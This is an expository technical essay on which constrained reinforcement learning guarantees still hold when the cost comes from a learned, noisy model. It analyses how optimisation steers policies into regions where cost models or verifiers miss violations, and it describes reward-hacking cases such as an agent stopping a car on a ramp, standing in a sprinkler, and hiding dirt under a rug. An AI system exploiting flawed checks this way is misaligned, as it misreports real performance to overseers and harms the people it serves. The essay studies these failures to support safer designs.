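# Which constrained reinforcement learning guarantees survive learned, noisy cost models

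## What constrained reinforcement learning promises, and on what assumptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

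Alongside the reward, constrained reinforcement learning tracks a cost, which measures harm or resource use, and limits how much of it the policy may incur. Engineers could instead subtract the cost from the reward as a penalty, but they would have to choose the penalty's weight, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn reward. With a limit, engineers specify how much cost is acceptable and the algorithm sets the weight.

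Most of the theory assumes that the environment supplies the cost, which is how *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) defines it. That is reasonable for a speed limit or a battery. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates such explicit constraints, which a computer can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which require a trained function to determine whether an action is acceptable in a given state. Constraints on harm to people are usually implicit. Safe RLHF, for example, gets its cost from human judgments. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) cites it as a way to keep language models both helpful and harmless.

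The true cost, c, is the harm that the constraint is meant to limit. The learned cost, ĉ, is the trained function that stands in for c. The algorithm uses only ĉ, although the theorems are about c.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. It also has a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less: what happens at step t has weight γ^t. Each policy π then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

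J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The expectation runs over the random start, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices. The agent's problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the cost limit. The set of policies that are feasible under the learned cost ĉ may differ from the set that are feasible under the true cost c.

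Many theorems drop the discount and use episodes of a fixed number of steps, H. For a hospital delivery robot, an episode might be a shift of H = 200 steps. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and a cost of 1 each time it bumps into someone, with a limit of two bumps per shift. In practice, a camera and a classifier would count the bumps, so the robot would train on the estimated cost ĉ.

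### The visit distribution

How often a policy reaches each state and action is its visit distribution, also called its occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the whole thing sum to one. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give a short proof, for fixed-length episodes, that expected total cost is linear in this distribution. The discounted version runs the same way. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

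J_c(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[c(s_t, a_t)] = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π) c(s, a).

Swapping the order of the two sums and collecting the terms for each state and action gives

J_c(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a).

So the expected total cost is the sum of single-step costs weighted by visit frequency. The same holds for reward.

This matters because averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state does not in general average their costs, since early actions affect which states come later. Averaging the policies' visit distributions does average their costs, and the result is itself the visit distribution of some policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact, which means that the set of visit distributions is convex. The problem is then to maximise a linear function over a convex set under a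 linear constraint, which is well understood and, with finitely many states and actions, is a linear program. Dividing the solution ρ(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the corresponding policy.

The best feasible policy may have to act at random. Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a detour, with reward 0 and cost 0. If the limit on expected cost is 0.3, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.3. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the detour and gets no reward.

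### What the theorems promise

"The constraint holds" can mean at least five different things in this literature, and they differ a great deal in strength.

The most basic promise is that an optimal feasible policy exists and that an algorithm can find it. For the hospital robot, training would end with a policy that delivers about as much as any policy averaging two bumps or fewer. Efroni and colleagues note that an optimal feasible policy exists if any feasible policy does, and that linear programming finds it when the transitions and costs are known. Paternain and colleagues reach the same optimum by strong duality, which replaces the limit with a penalty on cost. Neither result restricts what the agent does during training.

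Another promise covers each policy update. If the robot changes its policy a little after every batch of shifts, the new policy may average slightly more than two bumps. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound of this type, in which the possible excess shrinks with the size of the update. They contrast it with primal-dual methods, which adjust the penalty on cost during training and guarantee feasibility only at convergence. Achiam and colleagues' bound applies to an idealised update, which their code approximates. This is presumably why Wachi and colleagues leave the method's guarantee columns blank in their table of algorithms.

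A different sort of theorem adds up the violation over all K training episodes and shows that the total grows slowly. The robot may exceed two expected bumps on some shifts, but the excess per shift, averaged over training, falls towards zero. A total that grows like √K does this: a hundred times as many episodes means ten times the total and a tenth of the average. The definition of the total needs care, however. Efroni and colleagues define it in two ways:

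with cancellation: Σ_k ( J_c(π_k) − d )

without cancellation: Σ_k max( 0, J_c(π_k) − d )

If the robot's policies alternate between four expected bumps and none, the total violation after 100 shifts is zero with cancellation and 100 without it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier bounds for primal-dual methods all allowed cancellation, and the standard methods did alternate this way in their experiments. They give a primal-dual algorithm whose total violation without cancellation grows more slowly than K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) also bounds violation without cancellation, and reduces the lost reward to order √K.

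A still stronger promise is that every policy used in training is feasible. On each shift, from the first day on, the robot follows a policy that averages two bumps or fewer. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves this for small problems with finitely many states. The algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe. Once it has enough data, it picks only among policies that stay within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of their cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ, the learning data are not misleading and every policy keeps its average cost within the limit. Even then, a single shift can exceed the limit, because the guarantee covers only the average.

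Later work covers a wider range of problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) covers very large state spaces with a linear structure, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu et al., 2026) covers agents with several competing rewards. For agents built on deep neural networks, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a guarantee of this kind as typically impossible. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) have since proved such guarantees for continuous control problems like those robots face, under assumptions about how smoothly the environment behaves. Both papers also test neural-network versions on real hardware, but the support for those versions is experimental.

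The strictest promise is that no step is ever unsafe, in training or afterwards, so that a robot, for example, never bumps into anyone. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) prove this with certainty, not just high probability, for an agent that learns from yes-or-no safety labels. This promise is sometimes stricter than the task requires. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not empty its battery. Some guarantees that sound equally strict are weaker. Li and colleagues use "stepwise" safety to mean a limit on the expected cost at a step, so an individual step can still be unsafe.

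### Bad episodes under a limit that holds

All but the last of these promises concern expected cost, and an expected-cost limit allows individual bad trajectories. If the robot has no bumps on 49 shifts out of 50 and a hundred on the remaining one, it averages two per shift and is feasible. In the shortcut example, even with no error anywhere, the best policy incurs a cost of 1, more than three times the limit, in three episodes out of ten.

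Wachi and colleagues say such constraints concern "averaged" safety. They compare these constraints with stricter forms, which limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state or require the total cost to stay within the limit in every possible episode. The stricter forms usually reduce the reward a policy can achieve.

A limit on expected cost can sometimes also limit the probability of an unsafe episode. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discount, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.05 therefore means that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A limit of 2 gives no useful bound on that probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

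Guarantees also differ in when they apply. Of the surveyed methods that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected total cost, Wachi and colleagues credit only DOPE with guaranteed safety during training. The others have a guarantee only after convergence, or none.

### Slack, and the other assumptions

Slack is the limit d minus the smallest J_c(π) that any policy can reach. If the robot's safest policy still averages half a bump per shift, the slack is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Positive slack is Slater's condition, and most of the theorems above assume it.

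The size of the slack matters as well as its sign. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes needed to learn a policy whose reward is within ε of the best, in a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the final policy may also exceed the limit by ε, learning takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as with no constraint. If it may not exceed the limit at all, learning takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the slack, which is larger by a factor of (H/ζ)². For a shift of 200 steps and a slack of 1.5, that factor is nearly 18,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

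Safety during training requires more than positive slack, because the agent must also be able to identify a safe policy. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the learner is given a strictly safe policy and its costs at the start, and Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration generally ill-posed without some prior knowledge. For a cleaning robot, Bennett and colleagues suggest "don't move" as the known safe policy. Liu and colleagues get zero violation when the learner knows a safe policy. When it knows only that one exists and how much it costs, they keep total violation below a constant however long training lasts, but that total lets slack cancel violations.

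The table sets out the main assumptions behind the promises and what changes when ĉ takes the place of c.

| Assumption | An example of its use | What a learned cost changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known or observed cost | Vignola and colleagues treat only the dynamics as unknown; Wendl and colleagues add up the real cost during each episode | The algorithm adds up ĉ and gets no readings of c |
| Exact observations, or zero-mean noise | Bennett and colleagues use exact labels; Liu and colleagues allow zero-mean noise | Repeated readings settle on ĉ, whatever c is |
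| Exact constraint value | Müller and colleagues use it to prove that the latest policy converges, before they turn to learning from samples | An exact calculation returns the expected total of ĉ |
| Realizability: the true cost is in the class of functions the learner considers | Bennett and colleagues assume it for their safety labels | No function in the model's class may match c |
| Positive slack, or a known safe policy | Li and colleagues assume both | Slack by ĉ can differ from slack by c, and the "known safe" policy may be safe only by ĉ |
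| Smoothness: similar states and actions have similar costs | Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on how fast the cost can change | A bound for ĉ does not carry over to c |
| Fixed environment | Efroni and colleagues keep transitions and mean costs the same in every episode | Retraining ĉ changes the constraint partway through |

### Three things "noisy" can mean

The cost-model error is the difference between the learned cost ĉ and the true cost c at a given state and action. People call a learned cost noisy when this error takes any of three forms, which the theorems treat very differently.

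The theory covers independent zero-mean noise, where each reading is the true cost plus a random amount that averages to zero, whatever the state and action. Liu and colleagues assume this, and their margin of uncertainty for each state and action shrinks like 1/√N after N visits, so a hundred times as many readings cut the margin to a tenth. A bump sensor with electrical interference might have this kind of noise, but a trained classifier mostly does not. Once its weights are fixed, it normally gives the same input the same score every time, so repeating the query adds no information.

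With a fixed bias, ĉ is off by the same amount everywhere. If the hospital robot's classifier reads 0.01 too low at each step, it underestimates the total cost over 200 steps by 2, which is the entire limit. Collecting more readings makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

The remaining case is error that depends on where the policy goes. Suppose the classifier works well in the wards but misses every bump in a dim service corridor, so ĉ marks these steps safe when c counts them as unsafe. If the corridor makes up 1% of the steps in the classifier's training data, the average error looks negligible. But the corridor is a shortcut and ĉ shows no bumps there, so training sends the robot through it. Once half the robot's steps are in the corridor, and if bumps there are as frequent as before, the average error per step is fifty times as large. The classifier is the same,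 and the error grows because of a change in coverage, which is how well the data behind the cost model represent the states and actions that the new policy visits.

Experimenters can measure some of this. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes teams of simulated agents that train with a learned model of their environment that also predicts cost. Over the first million interactions of the robot-movement tasks, the experimenters logged predicted and actual cost, averaged over each training batch. The gap between the two averages estimates the bias, because errors on single samples largely cancel out. In one task the cost stayed at exactly zero until about 400,000 interactions, and the model neither predicted cost before that point nor missed the onset. This is good evidence about bias on the data the agents were then producing, but weaker evidence about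 missed violations, because a false alarm and a missed violation in the same batch offset each other. The cost in these tasks was also continuous, based on speed. In the paper's combat tasks, the cost is the loss of a unit, which is rare and irreversible, and the share of these losses that the model predicts remains to be measured.

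## How error in the learned cost becomes real violation

The effect of the classifier's blind spot in the dim corridor depends on how often the hospital robot goes there. A short identity lets us calculate this effect.

### Average error over the new policy's visits

Write e(s, a) = c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a) for the cost-model error, which is positive where the learned cost is too low. Expected total cost is the visit-weighted sum of single-step costs divided by 1 − γ, for ĉ as much as for c. Subtracting the learned total from the true one gives

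J_c(π) − J_ĉ(π) = E[c − ĉ] / (1 − γ),

where the expectation runs over π's own visit distribution. This is exact, and it holds for any policy and any learned cost, however bad. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the same identity for learned rewards. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model against a learned model of human preferences, and the gap between learned and true reward is again the average error over the new policy's own outputs.

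If an algorithm guarantees J_ĉ(π) ≤ d, the true cost therefore satisfies

J_c(π) ≤ d + E[c − ĉ] / (1 − γ).

When γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, so if the learned model underestimates cost by an average of 0.01 per step, the true total discounted cost is 1 higher than the estimate.

The identity depends on the classifier's expected error on the visits of the final policy, which does not exist until training ends, but engineers measure the classifier's accuracy on data they already have. Any useful bound has to relate the error on that data to the error on the final policy's visits.

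### Three bounds and what they need

Let μ(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions in the cost model's training data, and let w(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) be the visit ratio. A ratio of 10 means that the new policy visits a state-action pair ten times as often as that pair appears in the training data.

The worst-case bound uses only the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest value:

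|E[c − ĉ]| ≤ max |e|.

This bound assumes nothing about the policy, but it requires a limit on the error everywhere the policy might go, and no finite test set can establish that limit without further assumptions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that earlier work on misspecified rewards often assumed such a limit, while in many realistic cases the error in some states is arbitrarily large. For a yes-or-no classifier, a single missed violation that the policy could reach makes the bound 1, which is uninformative.

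The ratio bound rewrites the new policy's average as a weighted average over the training distribution:

E_π|e| = Σ μ(s, a) w(s, a) |e(s, a)| ≤ max w × E_μ|e|.

We can estimate the average error E_μ|e| from held-out examples with true labels. The largest ratio is harder to estimate, and it is infinite if the policy visits anything the training data left out.

The χ² bound applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same weighted average:

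Σ μ w |e| ≤ √(Σ μ w²) × √(Σ μ e²).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. The other one measures coverage. The χ² divergence between the two distributions is Σ μ (w − 1)², and because Σ μ w = 1, this equals Σ μ w² − 1. So

|E[c − ĉ]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error in training).

Tang and colleagues prove this for learned rewards and call √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient. They also split it into a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy, so a language model can lose coverage without further training if its users' prompts change.

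| Bound on the average error per step | What one must know | When it says nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error anywhere | A limit on the error at every state and action within reach | A yes-or-no classifier misses a single reachable violation |
| Average error × largest visit ratio | Average absolute error on the training distribution; the largest ratio | The policy visits something absent from the training data |
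| Root-mean-square error × √(1 + χ²) | Root-mean-square error on the training distribution; χ² | As above, or the ratios vary so much that χ² is infinite |

Which of the last two bounds is tighter depends on how the error is distributed. When the error has the same size everywhere, the χ² bound is tighter, because √(1 + χ²) is at most the square root of the largest ratio. When the error is 1 in a few places and zero elsewhere, the ratio bound can be tighter, because the root-mean-square of a rare error is much larger than its average.

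Both need a measurement of error against the true cost. Tang and colleagues point out that this is usually unavailable in RLHF, because human labels only record which of two responses someone preferred. One can compute the ratio for any sampled response, because a language model assigns each response an explicit probability, but rare responses with extreme ratios make the estimates unstable. Practitioners often clip the ratios, which removes the large values that χ² mostly depends on.

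If engineers had reliable figures for both factors, they could lower the limit during training by the size of the bound. The amount of reward lost would depend on that size.

### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a classifier labels each step safe (0) or unsafe (1), and its only errors on the training distribution are violations it labels safe, which make up 1% of steps. Now suppose a policy spends 25% of its steps on those missed violations and the rest on safe steps, in the same proportions as in the training data. Its learned cost is zero, so it satisfies any limit under ĉ, including d = 0. Its true violation rate is 25%, which is 50 bumps in a 200-step shift with a limit of two.

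The visit ratio is 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 in the missed region and 0.75 / 0.99 ≈ 0.76 elsewhere. The average error in training is 0.01 and the root-mean-square error is √0.01 = 0.1. For the coverage coefficient,

1 + χ² = 0.01 × 25² + 0.99 × 0.76² ≈ 6.82, and √6.82 ≈ 2.61.

The worst-case bound allows a violation rate of 100%, the ratio bound gives 0.01 × 25 = 25%, and the χ² bound gives 0.1 × 2.61 ≈ 26%. The last two almost exactly match the actual violation rate, which is high enough to break the constraint.

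This policy is also close to the training distribution by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That is the average of ln w over the new policy's visits, in units called nats:

0.25 × ln 25 + 0.75 × ln 0.76 ≈ 0.60 nats.

For comparison, drawing four responses from a language model and keeping the best produces an output distribution whose KL divergence from the original is at most ln 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64 nats, a limiting case of a formula in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). This can raise the probability of a region from 1% to at most about 3.9%, the chance that at least one of the four draws lands there. The policy above reaches 25% with a similar divergence because it changes the distribution only by moving probability into that region.

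### Why training finds the missed violations

A trained policy may well put a quarter of its visits in the one region where the classifier fails, because it can collect reward there without incurring any measured cost. A policy chosen at random would be unlikely to visit that region so often.

Suppose that at each step the robot can take a slow route (reward 1, no bump), a bright shortcut (reward 3, one bump that the classifier detects) or a dim shortcut (reward 3, one bump that it misses). The limit is 0.05 bumps per step. With the true cost, the best policy uses a shortcut 5% of the time and averages a reward of 1.1. With the learned cost, the best policy always takes the dim shortcut. It averages a reward of 3 and a learned cost of 0, but its true cost is one bump per step, twenty times the limit.

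False alarms do not offset this, because the optimal policy tends to avoid safe actions that the classifier flags as unsafe, since they count against the limit. Training therefore increases visits where ĉ is too low and reduces them where ĉ is too high. A cost model whose errors average zero on its training data can still have a large average error on the trained policy.

A penalty for straying from a reference policy slows this movement without changing its direction. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, uses the known form of the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output by its reference probability times exp(learned reward / η), where η is the penalty's weight. If outputs in the missed region have a learned reward Δ higher than all others, and nothing incurs a learned cost, the region's odds rise by a factor of exp(Δ/η). Raising its probability from 1% to 25% multiplies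 the odds by 33, which takes a reward advantage of about 3.5η because ln 33 ≈ 3.5.

The same logic applies to harms that the cost model omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources in which people value several attributes but the agent's objective includes only some of them. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent could otherwise lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. In their example of a content recommender, people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four may sum to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum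 is about 7.1 of each of those and none of the others, a total of 14.1. They also prove that, under certain conditions on preferences and resources, the loss has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

These results describe where optimisation ends up. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the path. In their setting an automatic checker rewards each response it accepts, and it accepts some wrong ones. These "accepted errors" are the counterpart of missed violations. Let H be the accepted errors, G the correct responses, N the rejected ones, and q the share of errors among accepted responses. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. When training follows the exact gradient, q grows if and only if

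(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The last term is never negative. It reflects that errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they already are, so with the directions held fixed, a larger q adds more to its own growth. The other term can be positive or negative. It is positive when whatever separates correct responses from rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses, as a confident tone might.

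In their simulations on a simple one-step task, the effect of training depended on what share of accepted responses were errors at the start. When the share was 10%, training improved both acceptance and correctness. At 30%, correctness first rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Because correctness can rise before it falls, a small pilot run that goes well is weak evidence about a longer one.

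Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The result shows that a checker can accept nearly all responses when few are correct. The planted hint makes this an extreme case, and the result does not indicate how often ordinary training produces this outcome. When the training also used true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, correctness reached 95.2%.

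Larger policies can make the problem worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt paired nine flawed rewards with four simulated environments and varied the size of the agent's network, among other things. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some size. In one traffic simulation, small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which raised the measured objective, average speed, but left the passengers stuck.

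No one can detect missed violations from the training log alone. Moya and colleagues prove this for checkers, and the same argument applies directly here. Two worlds can have the same environment, rewards r and learned cost ĉ but differ in the true cost c. In one, c equals ĉ everywhere, while in the other, c is 1 in some region where ĉ is 0. The algorithm uses only r and ĉ, so with the same random draws it produces the same policies and the same log in both worlds. Any alarm computed from that log therefore goes off equally often in both. Telling the worlds apart requires outside information, such as knowledge of which situations are dangerous or fresh labels on the new policy's behavior.

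### Picking the best of many policies that look feasible

Engineers usually train many policies with different settings and random seeds, discard those that appear to break the cost limit, and keep the best of the rest. Like training, this selection tends to favour policies whose cost the learned model underestimates.

Suppose a hundred candidate policies for the hospital robot each truly average three bumps per shift, when the limit is two. The estimate for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each policy then has a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one does is about 90%. The lowest estimate will typically be about 1.75 bumps.

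Zhang and colleagues show that if n estimates have errors with normal-like tails of scale σ, the expected error of the selected one is at most about √(2σ² ln n). With σ = 0.5, this bound is 1.5 bumps for a hundred candidates and only 2.1 for ten thousand. With heavier tails, where the probability of an error larger than t shrinks like exp(−t^θ) for some θ below 1, the growth is of order (ln n)^(1/θ). At θ = 1/2, going from a hundred candidates to ten thousand multiplies the selection error by about four, compared with 1.4 for normal-like tails.

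Running the selected policy for longer with the same classifier corrects errors that come from too few test shifts, but not errors in ĉ itself. Selecting by reward makes the problem worse, because policies that exceed the limit undetected tend to earn more than those that stay within it. The highest-earning policy among those that appear feasible is therefore more likely than an average one to appear feasible only because ĉ missed violations.

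### Staying close to a base policy

If error grows as the policy moves away from the data, one response is to limit how far it moves. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse how much this helps. They start with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and call a learned or hand-written reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

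Let k be the correlation, between 0 and 1, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the base policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits, they prove that

(gain in true reward) ≥ (1/k) × [ (gain in proxy reward) − √((1 − k²) χ²) ],

where each gain is an average per step and χ² compares the two visit distributions. The proof resembles that of the χ² bound. In standard units, the proxy minus k times the true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − k² under the base policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − k²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

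Replacing the rewards with −c and −ĉ turns this into a statement about constraints. If the learned cost falls by more than √((1 − k²) χ²) standard deviations, the true cost falls too. A policy that passes this test is feasible under the true cost whenever the base policy is.

The 1% classifier shows both outcomes. Let the base policy's visits match the training distribution, and suppose 4% of them are violations that the classifier detects, so that the true rate is 5% and the learned rate 4%. The correlation is a respectable 0.89. Consider two policies with zero learned cost:

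- One avoids the detected violations and otherwise behaves as before. Its χ² is 0.04, and the theorem certifies a true violation rate of at most 2.3%. The actual rate is 1.0%.
- The other also avoids them but makes 25% of its visits to the missed region. Its χ² is 5.8, and the theorem allows a rate of up to 27%. The actual rate is 25%.

These policies have identical learned costs and differ only in their divergence. Applying the theorem also requires k, and estimating k requires true labels on the base policy's visits. Even then, the theorem may certify nothing useful. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation below 1, there are environments where some policy improves on the base policy by both measures, but the theorem's right-hand side is not positive for any policy.

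They tested penalties based on the theorem in four simulated tasks and one language-model task. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and the glucose proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the gridworld, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all its tomatoes looked watered. The language model trained on a small reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

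| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on visits | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 | not run |
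| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. A penalty on changes in visits beat a penalty on changes in action probabilities in all four tasks where the two differ. The two penalties are the same for a language model that gives a single response, because its episode is one decision. They differ in the glucose task because giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give a guarantee like the one in their theorem.

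The difference between χ² and KL is smaller, and for the language model it is within the variation between runs. The figures are also optimistic for every penalty, because each entry uses whichever of several penalty weights did best on the true reward, a choice that an engineer who has only ĉ cannot make.

Laidlaw and colleagues doubt that constrained reinforcement learning avoids the difficulty. They think it moves the problem from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. That seems right for learned costs, because the theorem applies to an error in ĉ just as it does to an error in the reward.

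### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

RLHF normally uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference distribution. If the learned cost misses a region that holds 1% of that distribution, the policy's maximum share of visits to that region can be calculated exactly for a given KL limit. It is 8% at 0.1 nats, 25% at 0.6 nats, and 58% at 2 nats. At ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, the policy can spend all its time there.

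Moya and colleagues use a simpler but looser bound, under which the probability of accepted errors changes by at most √(KL/2). They also show that, with a reward between 0 and 1, a policy that starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient never diverges from it by more than (1 − p)/η nats, where p is the initial acceptance rate. With p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, that limit is 5 nats, which is more than enough for the policy to move entirely into a region that had 1% probability under the reference. A KL penalty therefore keeps errors rare only if they are already rare under the reference policy and the allowed divergence is small.

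When errors can be arbitrarily large, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an average learned reward as high as one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. To build such a policy, raise the probability of a reward above t to m/t, for some fixed m. The average reward rises by about m or more. The divergence is roughly

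(m/t) × ln[ (m/t) / P(reward > t) ].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence stays above a fixed level. The true reward of such a policy may be no better than the base policy's.

Relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without bound if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. However, missed violations break the independence condition by definition, because the error is 1 only where the true cost is 1.

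A yes-or-no classifier's error never exceeds 1 per step, so it cannot produce the unlimited version of this failure. The same is true of other bounded scores, although the 25% example still applies to them. A cost model trained on human comparisons often outputs an unbounded score, and then the tails of its error distribution matter. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, so this search did not find a way to raise reward much with little divergence. They caution that the errors in such models are probably not independent of quality, and that later reward models could have heavier tails.

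Zhang and colleagues replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weigh large visit ratios more heavily. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), so limiting it constrains the same quantity as the χ² bound. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its reward. Under an order-2 limit, the multiplier is proportional to the reward's excess over a threshold and is zero below it, so extreme scores affect the policy much less. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the gain in learned reward finite when the reward's tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), even for θ below 1.

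That rules out unlimited inflation, but the bound does not shrink to zero as the policy approaches the reference, and it concerns the learned reward. It remains open how much of a finite gain is real. Their experiments are encouraging because higher-order penalties kept learned and reference rewards closer together than KL did. In one set of experiments, the heavy tails were introduced artificially, since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In another, they came from deliberate attacks on the reward model.

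### A gridworld where the gap can be counted

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) gives a clear case in which limiting a cost does guarantee true performance. A simulated robot cleans a five-by-five grid that contains four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, so it gives both actions the same score, while the true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

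An agent trained on the sensor for 500 episodes covered two units and delivered none. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each cover action and for any dirt still in the robot's hands at the end of the 40 steps, with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. After 800 episodes this agent covered nothing and delivered two units. Both agents finished with a sensor score of 23 out of 24.

The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Half of every training batch for the second agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first agent never saw. An earlier version of the second agent drifted back towards the first agent's results once those demonstrations dropped out of its memory. Each agent also trained on a single layout. The final policy has a cost of 1 with no cover actions, which means it picked up one unit and never delivered it, although Osei describes it as free of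 both exploits.

The more interesting result is an identity. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or carried off without delivery. It adds 1 to the sensor's total in every case, and 1 to either the true reward or the cost. So in every episode,

gain in sensor score = true reward + cost.

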